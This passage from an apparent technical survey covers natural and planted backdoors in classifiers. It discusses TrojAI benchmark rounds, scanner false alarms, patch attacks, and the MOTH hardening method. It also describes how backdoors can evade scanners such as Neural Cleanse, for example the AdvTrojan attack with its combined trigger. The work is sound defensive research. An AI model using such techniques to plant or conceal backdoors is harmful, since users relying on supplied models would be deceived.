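More recent results are often more favourable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training. The training used an L∞ bound of 4/255, and the tests included L1 and L2 attacks as well as ordinary disturbances such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. With the most thorough training, the average rank correlation between accuracies on different kinds of input was 0.795, so models that did well on one kind usually did well on the others. On two of the datasets, the best model was more than 80% accurate on every kind of input.

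All the networks in the comparison had received adversarial training, so the correlation does not show that this training caused the wider robustness. A generally better network will also tend to do better on every test, including clean pictures. The attacks were small compared with natural triggers. The L1 limit was 75, enough to change 25 pixels completely, while the turtle-to-bird trigger described earlier covered about 205 pixels. The study did not test patches or colour filters.

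Evidence from universal perturbations bears more directly on natural backdoors. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern that pushes pictures towards a chosen class. They optimised it on CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and applied it to other models without access to them. Their main experiments allowed changes of up to 32/255, so the pattern could be well outside the bounds used to train robust models.

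| Dataset | Success on normally trained models | Success on robust models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% to 99% | 15% to 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85% to 98% | 16% to 45% |
| ImageNet | 67% on average | 6% to 12% |

The robust models, several of which combine adversarial training with other methods, were much harder to fool but not immune. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they still assigned between roughly one in 17 and one in 8 of the pictures with the pattern to the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, they labelled only 56% to 64% of the altered pictures correctly, so many of the others were assigned to wrong classes that the attacker had not chosen.

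These figures probably understate the risk from an attacker who has a copy of the model. A pattern optimised on CLIP may miss weaknesses specific to a robust model, and a direct search on that model could find them. Shafahi and colleagues optimised their universal attack on the robust model itself and it still had little effect, but the attack was untargeted and stayed within 8/255. Neither experiment measured how well a strong, targeted pattern optimised on the robust model would work.

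### Vision transformers and combined changes

Most studies of natural backdoors have used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides a picture into small squares and learns how much each square should influence the others, so it might respond differently to patches.

Adversarially trained transformers resisted the pattern of Xu, Dai and colleagues about as well as convolutional networks did. The pattern succeeded 7% to 12% of the time against two robust ViT models and about 7% of the time against three robust models of a related design, Swin, compared with averages of 63% and 41% for the normally trained versions. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, transformers performed more evenly than convolutional networks across kinds of change, but convolutional networks were the most accurate on every dataset. The choice of architecture alone does not seem to solve the transfer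 problem.

There is less evidence about patches on robust transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches on four ordinary pre-trained transformers and found success rates from 40.04% to 99.97%. The least vulnerable model was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the standard ImageNet. Patches had a success rate of 66.40% on a similar model pre-trained on the standard ImageNet, so training data can make a considerable difference even without adversarial training.

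Changes to a picture that are not part of the trigger can also help an attacker. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten ImageNet classifiers on patches combined with random noise. A ResNet-50 was 60.85% accurate on pictures with a patch, but 12.49% accurate when the pictures also contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. A patch that seems too weak on clean photographs may therefore work on pictures from a poor camera.

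## Adversarial training in the TrojAI benchmark models

The test team of the US government programme TrojAI trained thousands of image and text classifiers, poisoned about half of them, and challenged research groups to find the poisoned ones. In several rounds, the team used adversarial training on some or all of the models. The results show how adversarial training affected backdoor scanners, but they give only indirect evidence about the size of natural triggers.

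### How the programme worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, the first aim was to detect whether somebody had hidden a backdoor in a finished model. The scanners had to work on the finished model because organisations often use models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training data. A second phase, which began in 2022, covered more kinds of model and added methods for removing backdoors.

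IARPA paid teams from universities and companies to write the scanners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models and ran the tests with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. Majurski, Juba and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* that the teams submitted their scanners as software packages, NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. Tao, Liu and colleagues, whose research group at Purdue University was one of the funded teams, call the NIST model builders the "red team".

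A scanner had to give each model a probability of being poisoned. The main measure in the early rounds was cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Lower values are better, and a scanner that answers 50% for every model scores 0.69. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A scanner that gives a clean model a 99.9% probability of being poisoned scores 6.9 on that model, compared with 2.3 if it gives 90%.

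### Why Round 3 added adversarial training

The models in Round 2 classified invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes a training set of 1,104 such models, all more than 99% accurate, each with 5 to 25 classes. NIST had poisoned half of them. The trigger was either a coloured polygon on the sign or an Instagram filter over the whole picture, and it affected one, two or all of the classes.

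The triggers covered 2% to 25% of the image area, so even the smallest took up about five times as large a share of its image as the natural turtle-to-bird trigger. This difference helps a scanner less than it seems to, because trigger inversion often finds a working pattern much smaller than the one the attacker planted.

NIST opened Round 3 on 29 October 2020. In *Round 3 is Now Live!*, Kulp-McDowall (2020) told participants that the organisers were moving on because of the progress so far and "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". The new models were the same as before, except that NIST added adversarial training and varied the settings to find out how different kinds of adversarial training affect backdoor detection.

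Accounts differ on the purpose of the adversarial training. Tao, Liu and colleagues write that NIST used it from Round 3 onwards to suppress natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues write that it was meant to help the training converge, and that any link with the poisoning was unintentional. The second explanation is surprising, since adversarial training usually makes a task harder to learn. In a message written at the time, Kulp-McDowall mentions the false positives just before the change, but does not explicitly connect the two. Suppressing natural backdoors was therefore probably at least part of the purpose.

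### The settings in Round 3

In NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the training set contained 1,008 models, half of them poisoned, and the test set contained another 288. NIST trained each model with either PGD or the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, and varied the following settings.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| L∞ bound ε | 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255 |
| Share of batches attacked | 10% or 30% |
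| Number of PGD steps | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Size of each PGD step | 2ε divided by the number of steps |
| Size of the step in the one-step method | 1.2ε |

The PGD step sizes add up to 2ε regardless of the number of steps, which is just enough to move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other. Using more steps makes each one smaller, from ε with two steps to ε/8 with sixteen, so the search can follow the loss more closely.

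This was a mild form of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked pictures in every batch, whereas at least 70% of the batches in Round 3 contained only ordinary pictures. The Round 3 models also stayed above 99% accuracy, while the nine networks whose class distances Tao, Liu and colleagues measured each lost between 2 and 22 points of accuracy. In those measurements, full adversarial training increased the average class distance for German traffic signs by a little more than half. NIST's models had a similar task but were trained on far fewer attacked pictures, so their class distances probably increased less, at least at the lower values of ε.

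The design also limits what anyone can learn from Round 3. PGD has 24 combinations of settings and the one-step method has 6, so the 144 clean models in the test set average fewer than five per combination. Every model received some adversarial training, so the round has no untreated group. Round 2 is the nearest substitute, but the scanners also changed between the two rounds.

### Which later rounds kept it

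Round 4 opened in December 2020. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge Round 4 Train Dataset* (2021) describes another 1,008 traffic sign models, all adversarially trained and half poisoned. The main change was to the triggers. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that a model could now have several triggers at once and that a trigger could depend on a condition.

In Round 5 the programme switched to language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Text consists of separate words, so PGD cannot change it slightly as it can a pixel value. According to NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, the team instead used a fixed language model to convert each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it (768 for the model BERT). PGD or the one-step method then changed these numbers by up to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, and the sentiment classifier trained on the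 result.

Nobody knows how a small change to an embedding affects the content of a review, so NIST treated adversarial training as a way to vary the training data rather than as a defence against attacks. NIST also trained some models without it because its effect on scanners was unknown. These models gave Round 5 a comparison group, which Rounds 3 and 4 lacked.

Reese and colleagues include adversarial training among the settings they analyse for Round 6, which was also about sentiment. Later rounds included object detection, malicious PDF files and reinforcement learning, according to NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*. Image classification returned in September 2022 with Round 11. In *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, Majurski (2022) presented the round as a way to measure progress since Round 4.

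Reese and colleagues say that the Round 11 models had PGD training of varying strength. NIST's data page, *image-classification-sep2022*, lists no settings for this training, but it says that NIST inserted many more "spurious" triggers, which are trigger patterns that appear in the training pictures without any change of label. This matters for natural backdoors because clean models were trained on these pictures too. A clean model in Round 11 was therefore trained directly to ignore coloured polygons on signs, in addition to any adversarial training.

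### Did false alarms become rarer?

Tao, Liu and colleagues report that the top scanner in Round 4 still flagged 32 clean models as poisoned. Adversarial training had evidently not removed the problem, but it is harder to say whether the training had reduced it.

Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' scanners misjudged as poisoned. They used each team's best submission, left out teams whose best submission was too poor, and treated a probability above 50% as a verdict of "poisoned". The table shows the rounds for which the use of adversarial training is known.

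| Round | Task | Adversarial training | Clean models misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | None | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| 2 | Images | None | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| 3 | Images | All models | 11 of 144 (8%) |
| 4 | Images | All models | 6 of 144 (4%) |
| 5 | Text | Some models | 36 of 252 (14%) |
| 6 | Text | Used | 16 of 240 (7%) |
| 11 | Images | Varying strength | 1 of 108 (1%) |

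Rounds 2 and 3 are the most comparable, and the share rose between them, where NIST would have hoped for a decrease. But the numbers are small. If the true rate had been the same in both rounds, an increase at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Pooling the four early image rounds gives 9 of 122 models (7.4%) without adversarial training and 17 of 288 (5.9%) with it. The counts are compatible with a slight improvement, a slight deterioration or no effect.

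The low figure for Round 2 can be consistent with the complaints about false positives in that round. It measures how far the scanners made the same mistakes, so a team with a poor scanner could have raised many false alarms on models that other scanners classified correctly. The count also uses only each team's best submission.

The overall scores did not change much either. The best cross-entropy was 0.324 in Round 2, 0.300 in Round 3 and 0.322 in Round 4. Researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory also combined the best submissions of all teams, and the score of this combination improved from 0.334 in Round 2 to 0.204 in Round 3 and 0.228 in Round 4. Better scanners could explain this improvement as easily as adversarial training could. The teams had more experience by Round 3, and the combination had twice as many test models to learn from.

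Measuring the smallest triggers in clean models from Rounds 2 and 3 would test the effect of adversarial training more directly. The designs of the two rounds differ only in adversarial training, both sets of models are public, and the comparison would not depend on the quality of the scanners available at the time.

### Which clean models did the scanners misjudge?

Reese and colleagues call the commonly misjudged clean models "natural vulnerability candidates". They prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" suggests somebody intended it. They suspected these models contained natural backdoors that the scanners mistook for planted ones.

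Their notion of a natural vulnerability covers more than small patches. In one of their examples, a model learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. Adversarial training with a small perturbation bound would do little to discourage a model from using this feature, because a pitch is large and clearly visible.

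To find out what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of the other clean models. For a numerical setting such as ε, the test works as follows:

1. Take the distribution of ε among the candidates, for example the six candidates in Round 4.
2. Draw 10,000 random groups of the same size from all the clean models in the round.
3. Measure how much the candidates' distribution differs from that of each random group, and average the results. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
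4. Calculate the same average for each random group compared with the other random groups.
5. Count ε as significant if the candidates' average is larger than that of 95% of the random groups.

The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, which is useful for settings that take only a few values. For settings without a numerical order, such as the network design, the researchers used the largest difference in the share of any one category.

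In Round 4, ε was the only setting to pass the significance threshold. The candidates most often had the largest available ε, but many other clean models also had a large ε, and most teams judged them correctly. The researchers tested each setting separately, and about one in twenty would pass the threshold by chance, so one significant result based on six models is weak evidence on its own.

Round 5 had more candidates, and again they tended to have a larger ε than the other clean models. The adversarial training method and the source of the reviews were also significant. Half of the 36 candidates were trained on one of the eleven review collections, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Those reviews may encourage natural backdoors, or they may differ so much from the others that the scanners could not handle them.

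A more serious problem with the Round 5 result is that some supposedly clean models in the test set had a trigger. NIST's list of errors includes 47 models that it accidentally contaminated in this way, and it advises researchers to ignore the Round 5 data and use Round 6 instead. Reese and colleagues count 252 clean models, exactly half of the 504 in the test set, so they appear to include the contaminated ones, which would be nearly a fifth of the 252. If so, some of the 36 "false alarms" may have been correct detections.

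Reese and colleagues report that the candidates tended to have received stronger adversarial training, but not in every round. They think certain settings only raise the chance that scanners will misclassify a model, and that further work is needed to establish a cause or to show that the candidates have any natural vulnerabilities at all.

### A larger trigger can still look suspicious

The link between a large ε and false alarms is compatible with the measurements in which adversarial training increased class distances. Those measurements bear on whether a model has small natural triggers, which is a separate question from whether a scanner misclassifies the model. Adversarial training can therefore make a model harder to attack and also make a scanner more likely to raise a false alarm on it.

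Adversarial training can cause the outlier test of Neural Cleanse to flag a clean model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the smallest triggers for a clean model's labels have a median size of 60 and a spread of 10, and the trigger for one label has size 45. Its anomaly index is (60 − 45) / 10 = 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so the scanner passes the model. Now suppose adversarial training triples the median and the spread to 180 and 30, but only doubles that label's trigger to 90, because its class closely resembles another. The index rises to (180 − 90) / 30 = 3, and the scanner reports a backdoor even though an attacker would need a trigger twice as large as before.

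Uneven growth of this kind is plausible, since distances between similar classes cannot grow much. Scanners that examine a model's weights instead of searching for a trigger could misjudge models for another reason. They learn from example models what clean and poisoned weights look like, and adversarial training adds differences between models that have nothing to do with poisoning. A model with ε at the upper end of the range may look unusual for that reason alone. Neither explanation has direct support from the TrojAI data, because the analysis of misjudged models did not measure their triggers.

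### Patch attacks on the Round 11 models

The TrojAI researchers looked for natural backdoors directly by attacking the Round 11 models. Reese and colleagues point out that PGD training is not designed for the triggers in this round, which were either filters or polygons on the sign. They searched only for patches similar to the polygons, because most teams had other ways to find the filters.

A patch had to look as if it had gone through the same process as the original training pictures. NIST had generated these by pasting a sign onto a road scene, adding the trigger and then applying effects such as rain and fog. Some of these steps are not differentiable, so the researchers built a simplified version of the process that is. They then optimised each patch to make the model misclassify pictures of one sign as the same wrong class each time.

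They tried three sizes in two positions. The pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels.

| Position | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 48 × 48 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
| On the traffic sign | 50–75% of the sign | 35–50% of the sign | 5–15% of the sign |

For each type of patch, they attacked each model five times with different random starting points and a randomly chosen sign. The small patch on the sign corresponds to NIST's own triggers.

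Large background patches nearly always worked, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Medium ones were slightly less successful. The small background patch usually had a median success rate below 20%, although it did much better on some models. Small patches on the sign were more effective on average than small background ones, probably because they interfere with the object the model has to recognise.

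The small background patch covers about 0.4% of the picture, the same share as the turtle-to-bird trigger, which changed the class of over 90% of the turtles. Adversarial training should not be credited with the whole difference, because the turtle-to-bird search could choose which pixels to change, while the background patch had to stay in a corner that contains no sign.

#### Finding the planted trigger by accident

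Clean and poisoned models responded to the patches in much the same way, except that medium and small patches on the sign reached the highest success rates only on poisoned models. The researchers therefore examined the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. When NIST had planted a trigger for the attacked sign, 73% of these patches led to the trigger's target class. Many of those also looked like the trigger, so the search had rediscovered the backdoor. For other signs, only 18% led to the target class of a planted trigger.

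One patch reproduced the effect of a planted Instagram filter, although the patch covered only part of the sign and the filter changes the whole picture. A scanner that looks only for patches can therefore sometimes detect other kinds of backdoor.

The researchers then removed every patch that shared a victim class or a target class with a planted trigger. After that, all six types of patch succeeded about as often on clean models as on poisoned ones. None of the small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while NIST's planted triggers worked almost every time. (Reese and colleagues' sentence about the 80% limit seems to lack a "not", but it agrees with their other results only if it refers to the patches that remained.)

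#### Does the pattern matter?

A patch on a sign might work just by hiding part of it. To check this, the researchers replaced the optimised patterns with a black patch, random noise, or a traffic sign that the model had never learned. In the background, black and noisy patches had no effect at any size, and the unknown sign was much less effective than an optimised pattern. On the sign, large patches of any kind had some effect. At the small size, the success rates of noise and unknown signs were almost always below 10%, while black patches occasionally did better. The optimised patterns were the most effective in every case, so hiding the sign cannot explain most of their success.

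#### How much the attacks reveal

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that these vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's results. The second conclusion fits the earlier count. Only one of the 108 clean models in the Round 11 test set was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, so natural backdoors could have caused very few shared false alarms.

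The 80% limit is a less reassuring measure of the models' vulnerability. Models in this round had up to about 130 classes, which gives 16,770 ordered pairs. Five attempts, each on a randomly chosen sign, test only a tiny fraction of them. A real attacker would look for the weakest pair and could spend much longer on it. Reese and colleagues warn that the natural patches reached worrying success rates.

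Round 11 also cannot show how much adversarial training helped. The published results do not break down the patches' success by the strength of the PGD training, and the spurious triggers could also explain any resistance to the patches. A model that has seen many polygons on signs, always with the correct label, should resist polygon-shaped patches even without adversarial training. For small patches on signs, exposure to these polygons probably matters more than PGD training, because the polygons change the image in the same way as the patches.

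### Are planted backdoors harder to find?

Adversarial training also affects poisoned models. The Applied Physics Laboratory studied this with Tetrad, a program that searches a table for possible causal links. Each row described one poisoned model, and the columns listed its training settings, its triggers, and the probabilities assigned by the best scanner and by the combination of all teams' scanners.

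In Rounds 4 and 6, Tetrad found a possible link between adversarial training and the performance of the best scanner. In each round, the link could mean that adversarial training affects the scanner's performance or that an unrecorded factor affects both. The same analysis was inconclusive for Round 10, which covered object detection.

Reese and colleagues call the influence strong and consistent between rounds, but their example from Round 4 looks weaker than that. They divide the number of training iterations into three levels, and poisoned models at the middle level seemed slightly easier to detect than those at the lowest and highest levels. If adversarial training steadily concealed backdoors, detection should become harder with each level. Models with two triggers were more clearly recognisable than models with one.

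They still consider it plausible that adversarial training hides backdoors from trigger inversion, and draw a comparison with WaNet, the attack that slightly warps the whole picture. WaNet has a "noise" mode that also trains the model on pictures with other distortions and their correct labels. This made the model learn the warping itself instead of its small pixel-level side effects, and Neural Cleanse then found larger triggers that stood out less. Adversarial training could likewise remove pixel-level shortcuts to a planted backdoor, although it trains on changes computed to raise the loss rather than on variations of the trigger.

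Whether this helps or harms a scanner depends on which triggers grow more. The table shows how the anomaly index of the infected label in the poisoned traffic sign model discussed earlier would change in some hypothetical cases.

| Effect of adversarial training | Median | Spread | Infected label | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 3.65 |
| All triggers triple in size | 193.4 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 3.65 |
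| Only the natural triggers triple | 193.4 | 39.7 | 16.1 | 4.46 |
| Only the planted trigger triples | 64.5 | 13.2 | 48.4 | 1.22 |

NIST presumably hoped for the third row, where natural triggers grow and the planted one stands out more. The comparison with WaNet suggests the fourth, where the index falls below the threshold of 2 and the scanner misses the backdoor. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, most scanners were less accurate on adversarially trained models, which suggests that any benefit to scanners is unreliable. But those tests count missed backdoors and false alarms together, so they cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

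### Are backdoors easier to plant?

Adversarial training does not prevent an attacker from planting a backdoor by poisoning the data. In Round 4, every model was adversarially trained, and half had a working backdoor. This is partly because adversarial training trains the model to keep a picture's given label under every small change, even when the picture carries the attacker's patch and the label is the wrong one the attacker chose.

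A patch is also the kind of feature that adversarial training favours. It can change pixel values by most of their range, so a perturbation of 16/255 cannot erase or imitate it. In the earlier example with two features, the adversarially trained model stopped using the weak feature and kept using the strong one. A visible patch that always comes with the same label is a very strong feature, and a model that has stopped using many fragile features might rely on it even more.

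A faint trigger whose changes are all smaller than ε is different, because PGD can add it, or something close to it, to a clean picture that keeps its correct label. Training on these attacked pictures teaches the model to ignore the trigger, which works against the poisoned pictures that teach it to respond to the trigger. TrojAI offers no evidence on this case because its image triggers were visible polygons and filters.

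Earlier research had described a trade-off between robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to backdoors. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021) cite this trade-off in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* as a warning against studying one kind of attack at a time. Their attack, AdvTrojan, exploits the gap between defences against the two kinds of attack. It poisons the training data so that the model fails only when a picture contains both a fixed trigger and a small adversarial perturbation.

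| Picture | Answer of the infected model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Correct |
| With the trigger only | Correct |
| With an adversarial perturbation only | Correct |
| With both | Wrong |

The trigger moves the picture close to the decision boundary, and the perturbation pushes it across. Neural Cleanse can miss the planted trigger because the trigger does not change the model's answer by itself. A user who tests the model with ordinary adversarial examples will also find nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness" because the model resists perturbations only when the trigger is absent.

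In most of the experiments, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time despite the defences tested. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, it requires a perturbation for each picture, but once the trigger is in the picture, a single-step attack or a perturbation computed on a different model is enough. High accuracy under PGD attack therefore cannot show that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors.

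## Training directly against triggers between classes

Any protection that adversarial training gives against triggers is a side effect. A more direct approach is to search the model for triggers and train it to classify images correctly despite them. Tao, Liu and colleagues found two problems with this approach. A trigger changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, so one training step can move the decision boundary a long way and a later step can move it back. Searching every pair of classes is also slow. They designed MOTH, an extra training stage for a finished model, to deal with both problems. The model may have had normal or adversarial training, and may even contain a planted backdoor.

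### The steps of MOTH

1. Warm up by searching, for each target class, for one universal trigger that turns samples of all the other classes into that class. Record how far the loss falls for each of the other classes during the search.
2. Choose a pair of classes. With probability ε = 0.3 the choice is random, and otherwise MOTH takes the pair with the highest score. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the radius of an L^p bound.)
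3. Search for the smallest trigger in each direction, from class a to class b and from b to a.
4. Stamp each trigger on samples of its victim class, keep their true labels, and update the model's weights.
5. Compare the new triggers with the previous ones for the same pair, update the pair's score, and return to step 2. Stop when the model has lost a preset amount of accuracy.

The warm-up gives a rough idea of which pairs of classes are far apart. If samples of a class start with a high loss for the target label and the search has to reduce it a lot, the two classes are probably very different and their distance has room to grow. Ten classes need only 10 searches, rather than one for each of the 90 ordered pairs.

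The score of a pair combines this early estimate, U, with the growth that MOTH has observed since, V:

W = (1 − α)U + αV

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over the first thousand rounds after the warm-up. V is the sum of the relative growth in a pair's distance from each time MOTH trained on it, with the weight of earlier results halved whenever a new one is added. If the distance grew by 20%, then by 10%, and then not at all, V is 0.2/4 + 0.1/2 + 0 = 0.1. A pair whose distance has stopped growing therefore soon drops down the ranking.

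Class pairs differ a lot in how much their distance grows. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet20, the distance from birds to horses rose from 37 to 61 within 38 rounds and then stayed there, while the distance between deer and horses hardly grew. The random choices in step 2 guard against underestimating a promising pair, which can happen because MOTH estimates growth from one small batch of pictures at a time.

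MOTH also saves time by reusing triggers. A search from a random start usually needs several hundred steps, many of them to find a pattern that works. The trigger from the previous round typically still works on 40% to 60% of the new samples, so MOTH starts from it and raises λ, the search's weight on trigger size, from 0.001 to 0.2 to make it smaller. If the search then finds no working trigger, MOTH returns λ to 0.001 in the next round.

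### Why both directions have to be trained together

When Tao, Liu and colleagues trained on one direction at a time, the distances between classes oscillated. Between rounds 250 and 400, for example, the distance from aeroplanes to deer shrank while the distance from deer to aeroplanes kept growing. Both distances grew steadily when each round included both directions.

In the linear classifier discussed earlier, shifting the boundary away from one class brings it closer to the other. If a training step contains only aeroplanes stamped with a deer trigger, the model can easily reduce the loss by shifting the boundary towards the deer. This makes deer easier to misclassify as aeroplanes, and a later step on deer stamped with an aeroplane trigger pushes the boundary back. If a batch contains both kinds of stamped picture, a shift in either direction raises the loss on one kind, so the model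 has to rotate the boundary, which can increase its distance from both classes.

MOTH also searches for the two triggers jointly, with a single loss. Tao, Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps either trigger from pushing the boundary too hard. How it would do this is unclear, because each trigger affects only samples from its own victim class, so the search could minimise the two parts of the loss separately. The benefit more likely comes from training on both triggers in the same batch.

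They tested the parts of the method by leaving each one out in turn, using the same ResNet20.

| Version | Increase in class distance | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MOTH | 108.62% | 1.18 points | 30 minutes |
| One direction at a time | 78.90% | 0.83 points | 35 minutes |
| No reuse of triggers or change of λ | 95.59% | 0.87 points | 45 minutes |
| Warm-up on every pair separately | 99.53% | 1.08 points | 52 minutes |
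| No scheduler, all pairs treated equally | 112.84% | 2.74 points | 120 minutes |

Training in both directions made the largest difference to class distance. The one-directional version also lost less accuracy, so training it until its accuracy was equally low might have narrowed the difference. The scheduler mostly saves time. Without it, the distances grew slightly more, but accuracy fell by more than twice as much.

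For models with more classes, the scheduler can also limit the increase in average class distance. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, training on all pairs equally raised the average distance from 56.93 to 167.42, while MOTH raised it to only 117.30. Neither method reduced accuracy, but training on all pairs equally took 28 hours, while MOTH took 74 minutes.

### Comparison with adversarial training

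The table compares MOTH applied to normally trained networks, adversarial training alone, and MOTH applied after adversarial training. Each cell gives the average class distance, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and network | MOTH | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 109.70 (90.34%) | 209.59 (74.87%) | 270.57 (74.04%) |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 121.64 (86.81%) | 189.49 (73.94%) | 276.93 (73.47%) |
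| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 92.93 (91.48%) | 201.07 (76.00%) | 326.85 (75.08%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 113.46 (91.25%) | 195.90 (78.45%) | 297.40 (77.63%) |
| SVHN, NiN | 131.39 (94.99%) | 90.10 (91.63%) | 136.96 (91.40%) |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 160.65 (94.49%) | 78.27 (92.94%) | 137.68 (92.52%) |
| LISA, small CNN | 178.31 (96.31%) | 213.70 (75.43%) | 278.11 (74.72%) |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 177.41 (98.30%) | 215.07 (80.54%) | 283.53 (81.25%) |
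| GTSRB, NiN | 117.30 (95.55%) | 88.51 (90.96%) | 142.10 (90.32%) |

MOTH produced larger class distances and higher accuracy than adversarial training on SVHN and GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 and LISA, its distances were smaller, but its accuracy was 13 to 21 percentage points higher. The choice between the two methods on those datasets depends on how much accuracy the user can give up.

Combining MOTH with adversarial training usually gave the largest distances. Across the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks other than the ResNet50, MOTH increased the distances of the adversarially trained models by 53.18% on average without lowering their average accuracy under PGD attack. For the SVHN ResNet32, however, MOTH alone gave a larger distance than the combination did.

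The combination also put the ImageNet examples in the order most people would expect, which adversarial training alone had not done. The triggers for the three measured pairs ranged in size from 1,981 to 2,368. Some of the patterns now resembled the whole body of a bird, which suggests the model relied less on meaningless features.

MOTH cannot replace adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples. A later paper, *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), reports the accuracy of the nine normally trained networks under PGD attack before and after MOTH. The CIFAR-10 ResNet20's accuracy was 0.00% both times. The SVHN ResNet32 improved the most, from 0.20% to 7.90%, compared with 58.30% after adversarial training.

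#### Training time

MOTH was much faster than adversarial training for the larger networks. For the same five CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, adversarial training took 498 minutes on average, while normal training followed by MOTH took 112. But a trigger search takes much longer than training a small network. The GTSRB model took less than 5 minutes to train and 74 minutes to harden. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), from another research group, reports a similar imbalance for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 0.9 minutes for training and 8 for MOTH. It also warns that the computation required rises steeply for tasks with many classes, such as face recognition.

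#### Which average to use

Tao, Liu and colleagues give different figures for MOTH's average increase in class distance: 177.63% in the abstract, 149.9% in the conclusion, and, in the introduction, 119.87% for normally trained models and 52.87% for adversarially trained ones. The introduction's figures match the results for the nine networks above. The abstract's figure matches an average over all 48 clean models in the paper, 30 of which came from the TrojAI competition and had especially large gains. The results for each group of models are more informative than the pooled figures.

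### MOTH on the TrojAI models

The 30 TrojAI models came from Round 4, so NIST had already given them a mild form of adversarial training. MOTH increased their class distances by a further 232.39% on average, compared with 154.70% for training on universal triggers. Training on all pairs equally increased the distances by 239.98%, but took about 19 hours per model, compared with 2 hours for MOTH.

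#### Fewer false alarms

Tao, Liu and colleagues applied MOTH to the 32 clean models that the best Round 4 scanner had flagged as poisoned, and ran the scanner again. It flagged only 6 of them and still detected all the poisoned models it had found before. The hardened models lost 0.13% accuracy on average.

At least some of the remaining false alarms seem unavoidable. In one model, two traffic signs differ only by an arrow in the centre. MOTH raised the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, or about 36 by 36 pixels, but injected triggers can be just as large. Tao, Liu and colleagues compare the trigger between these signs with an injected one of size 4,215, and a scanner that goes by size could not tell the two apart.

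Tao, Liu and colleagues hardened only the 32 models they already knew to be clean, so the experiment does not show that users can reduce false alarms by hardening every model before they scan it. MOTH also removes planted backdoors, so hardening every model first would leave few for the scanner to find. The method is more useful to a supplier, who could harden a model and publish its class distances. If somebody later poisoned the model, the affected distance would probably be much smaller than the published one. This helps only if the supplier is honest and users have a trustworthy copy of the published distances.

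#### Removing planted backdoors

Planting a backdoor brings two classes very close together, so a method that moves all classes apart should also remove the backdoor. Tao, Liu and colleagues tested this with MOTH on 59 poisoned models from Round 4, whose triggers were polygons stamped on the traffic signs. Using only 5% of the original training data, MOTH reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100% to about 1%. The best of three other removal methods reduced it to 26.75%.

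One of those methods, from Neural Cleanse, retrains the model on the single smallest trigger it can find. It fully removed only 7 of the 59 backdoors. The smallest trigger in a poisoned model may be a natural one, in which case retraining on it leaves the planted backdoor in place. MOTH works on many pairs of classes in turn, so it does not depend on identifying the planted trigger.

### From patches to filters and text

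MOTH normally trains on patches, but Tao, Liu and colleagues also tried it on models poisoned with other triggers. It lowered the success rate of reflection triggers to 9% on average. It was less effective against triggers that add part of another picture, which still succeeded 18% to 45% of the time.

In 28 models poisoned with Instagram filters, MOTH reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 3% or less in 23 cases. A second version searched for filters instead of patches, using the measure of filter size described earlier. It removed the backdoor almost completely from 27 of the 28 models and reduced its success rate to around 10% in the other. The rest of the method stayed the same, so MOTH can serve as a general training procedure if the user knows which kind of trigger to search for.

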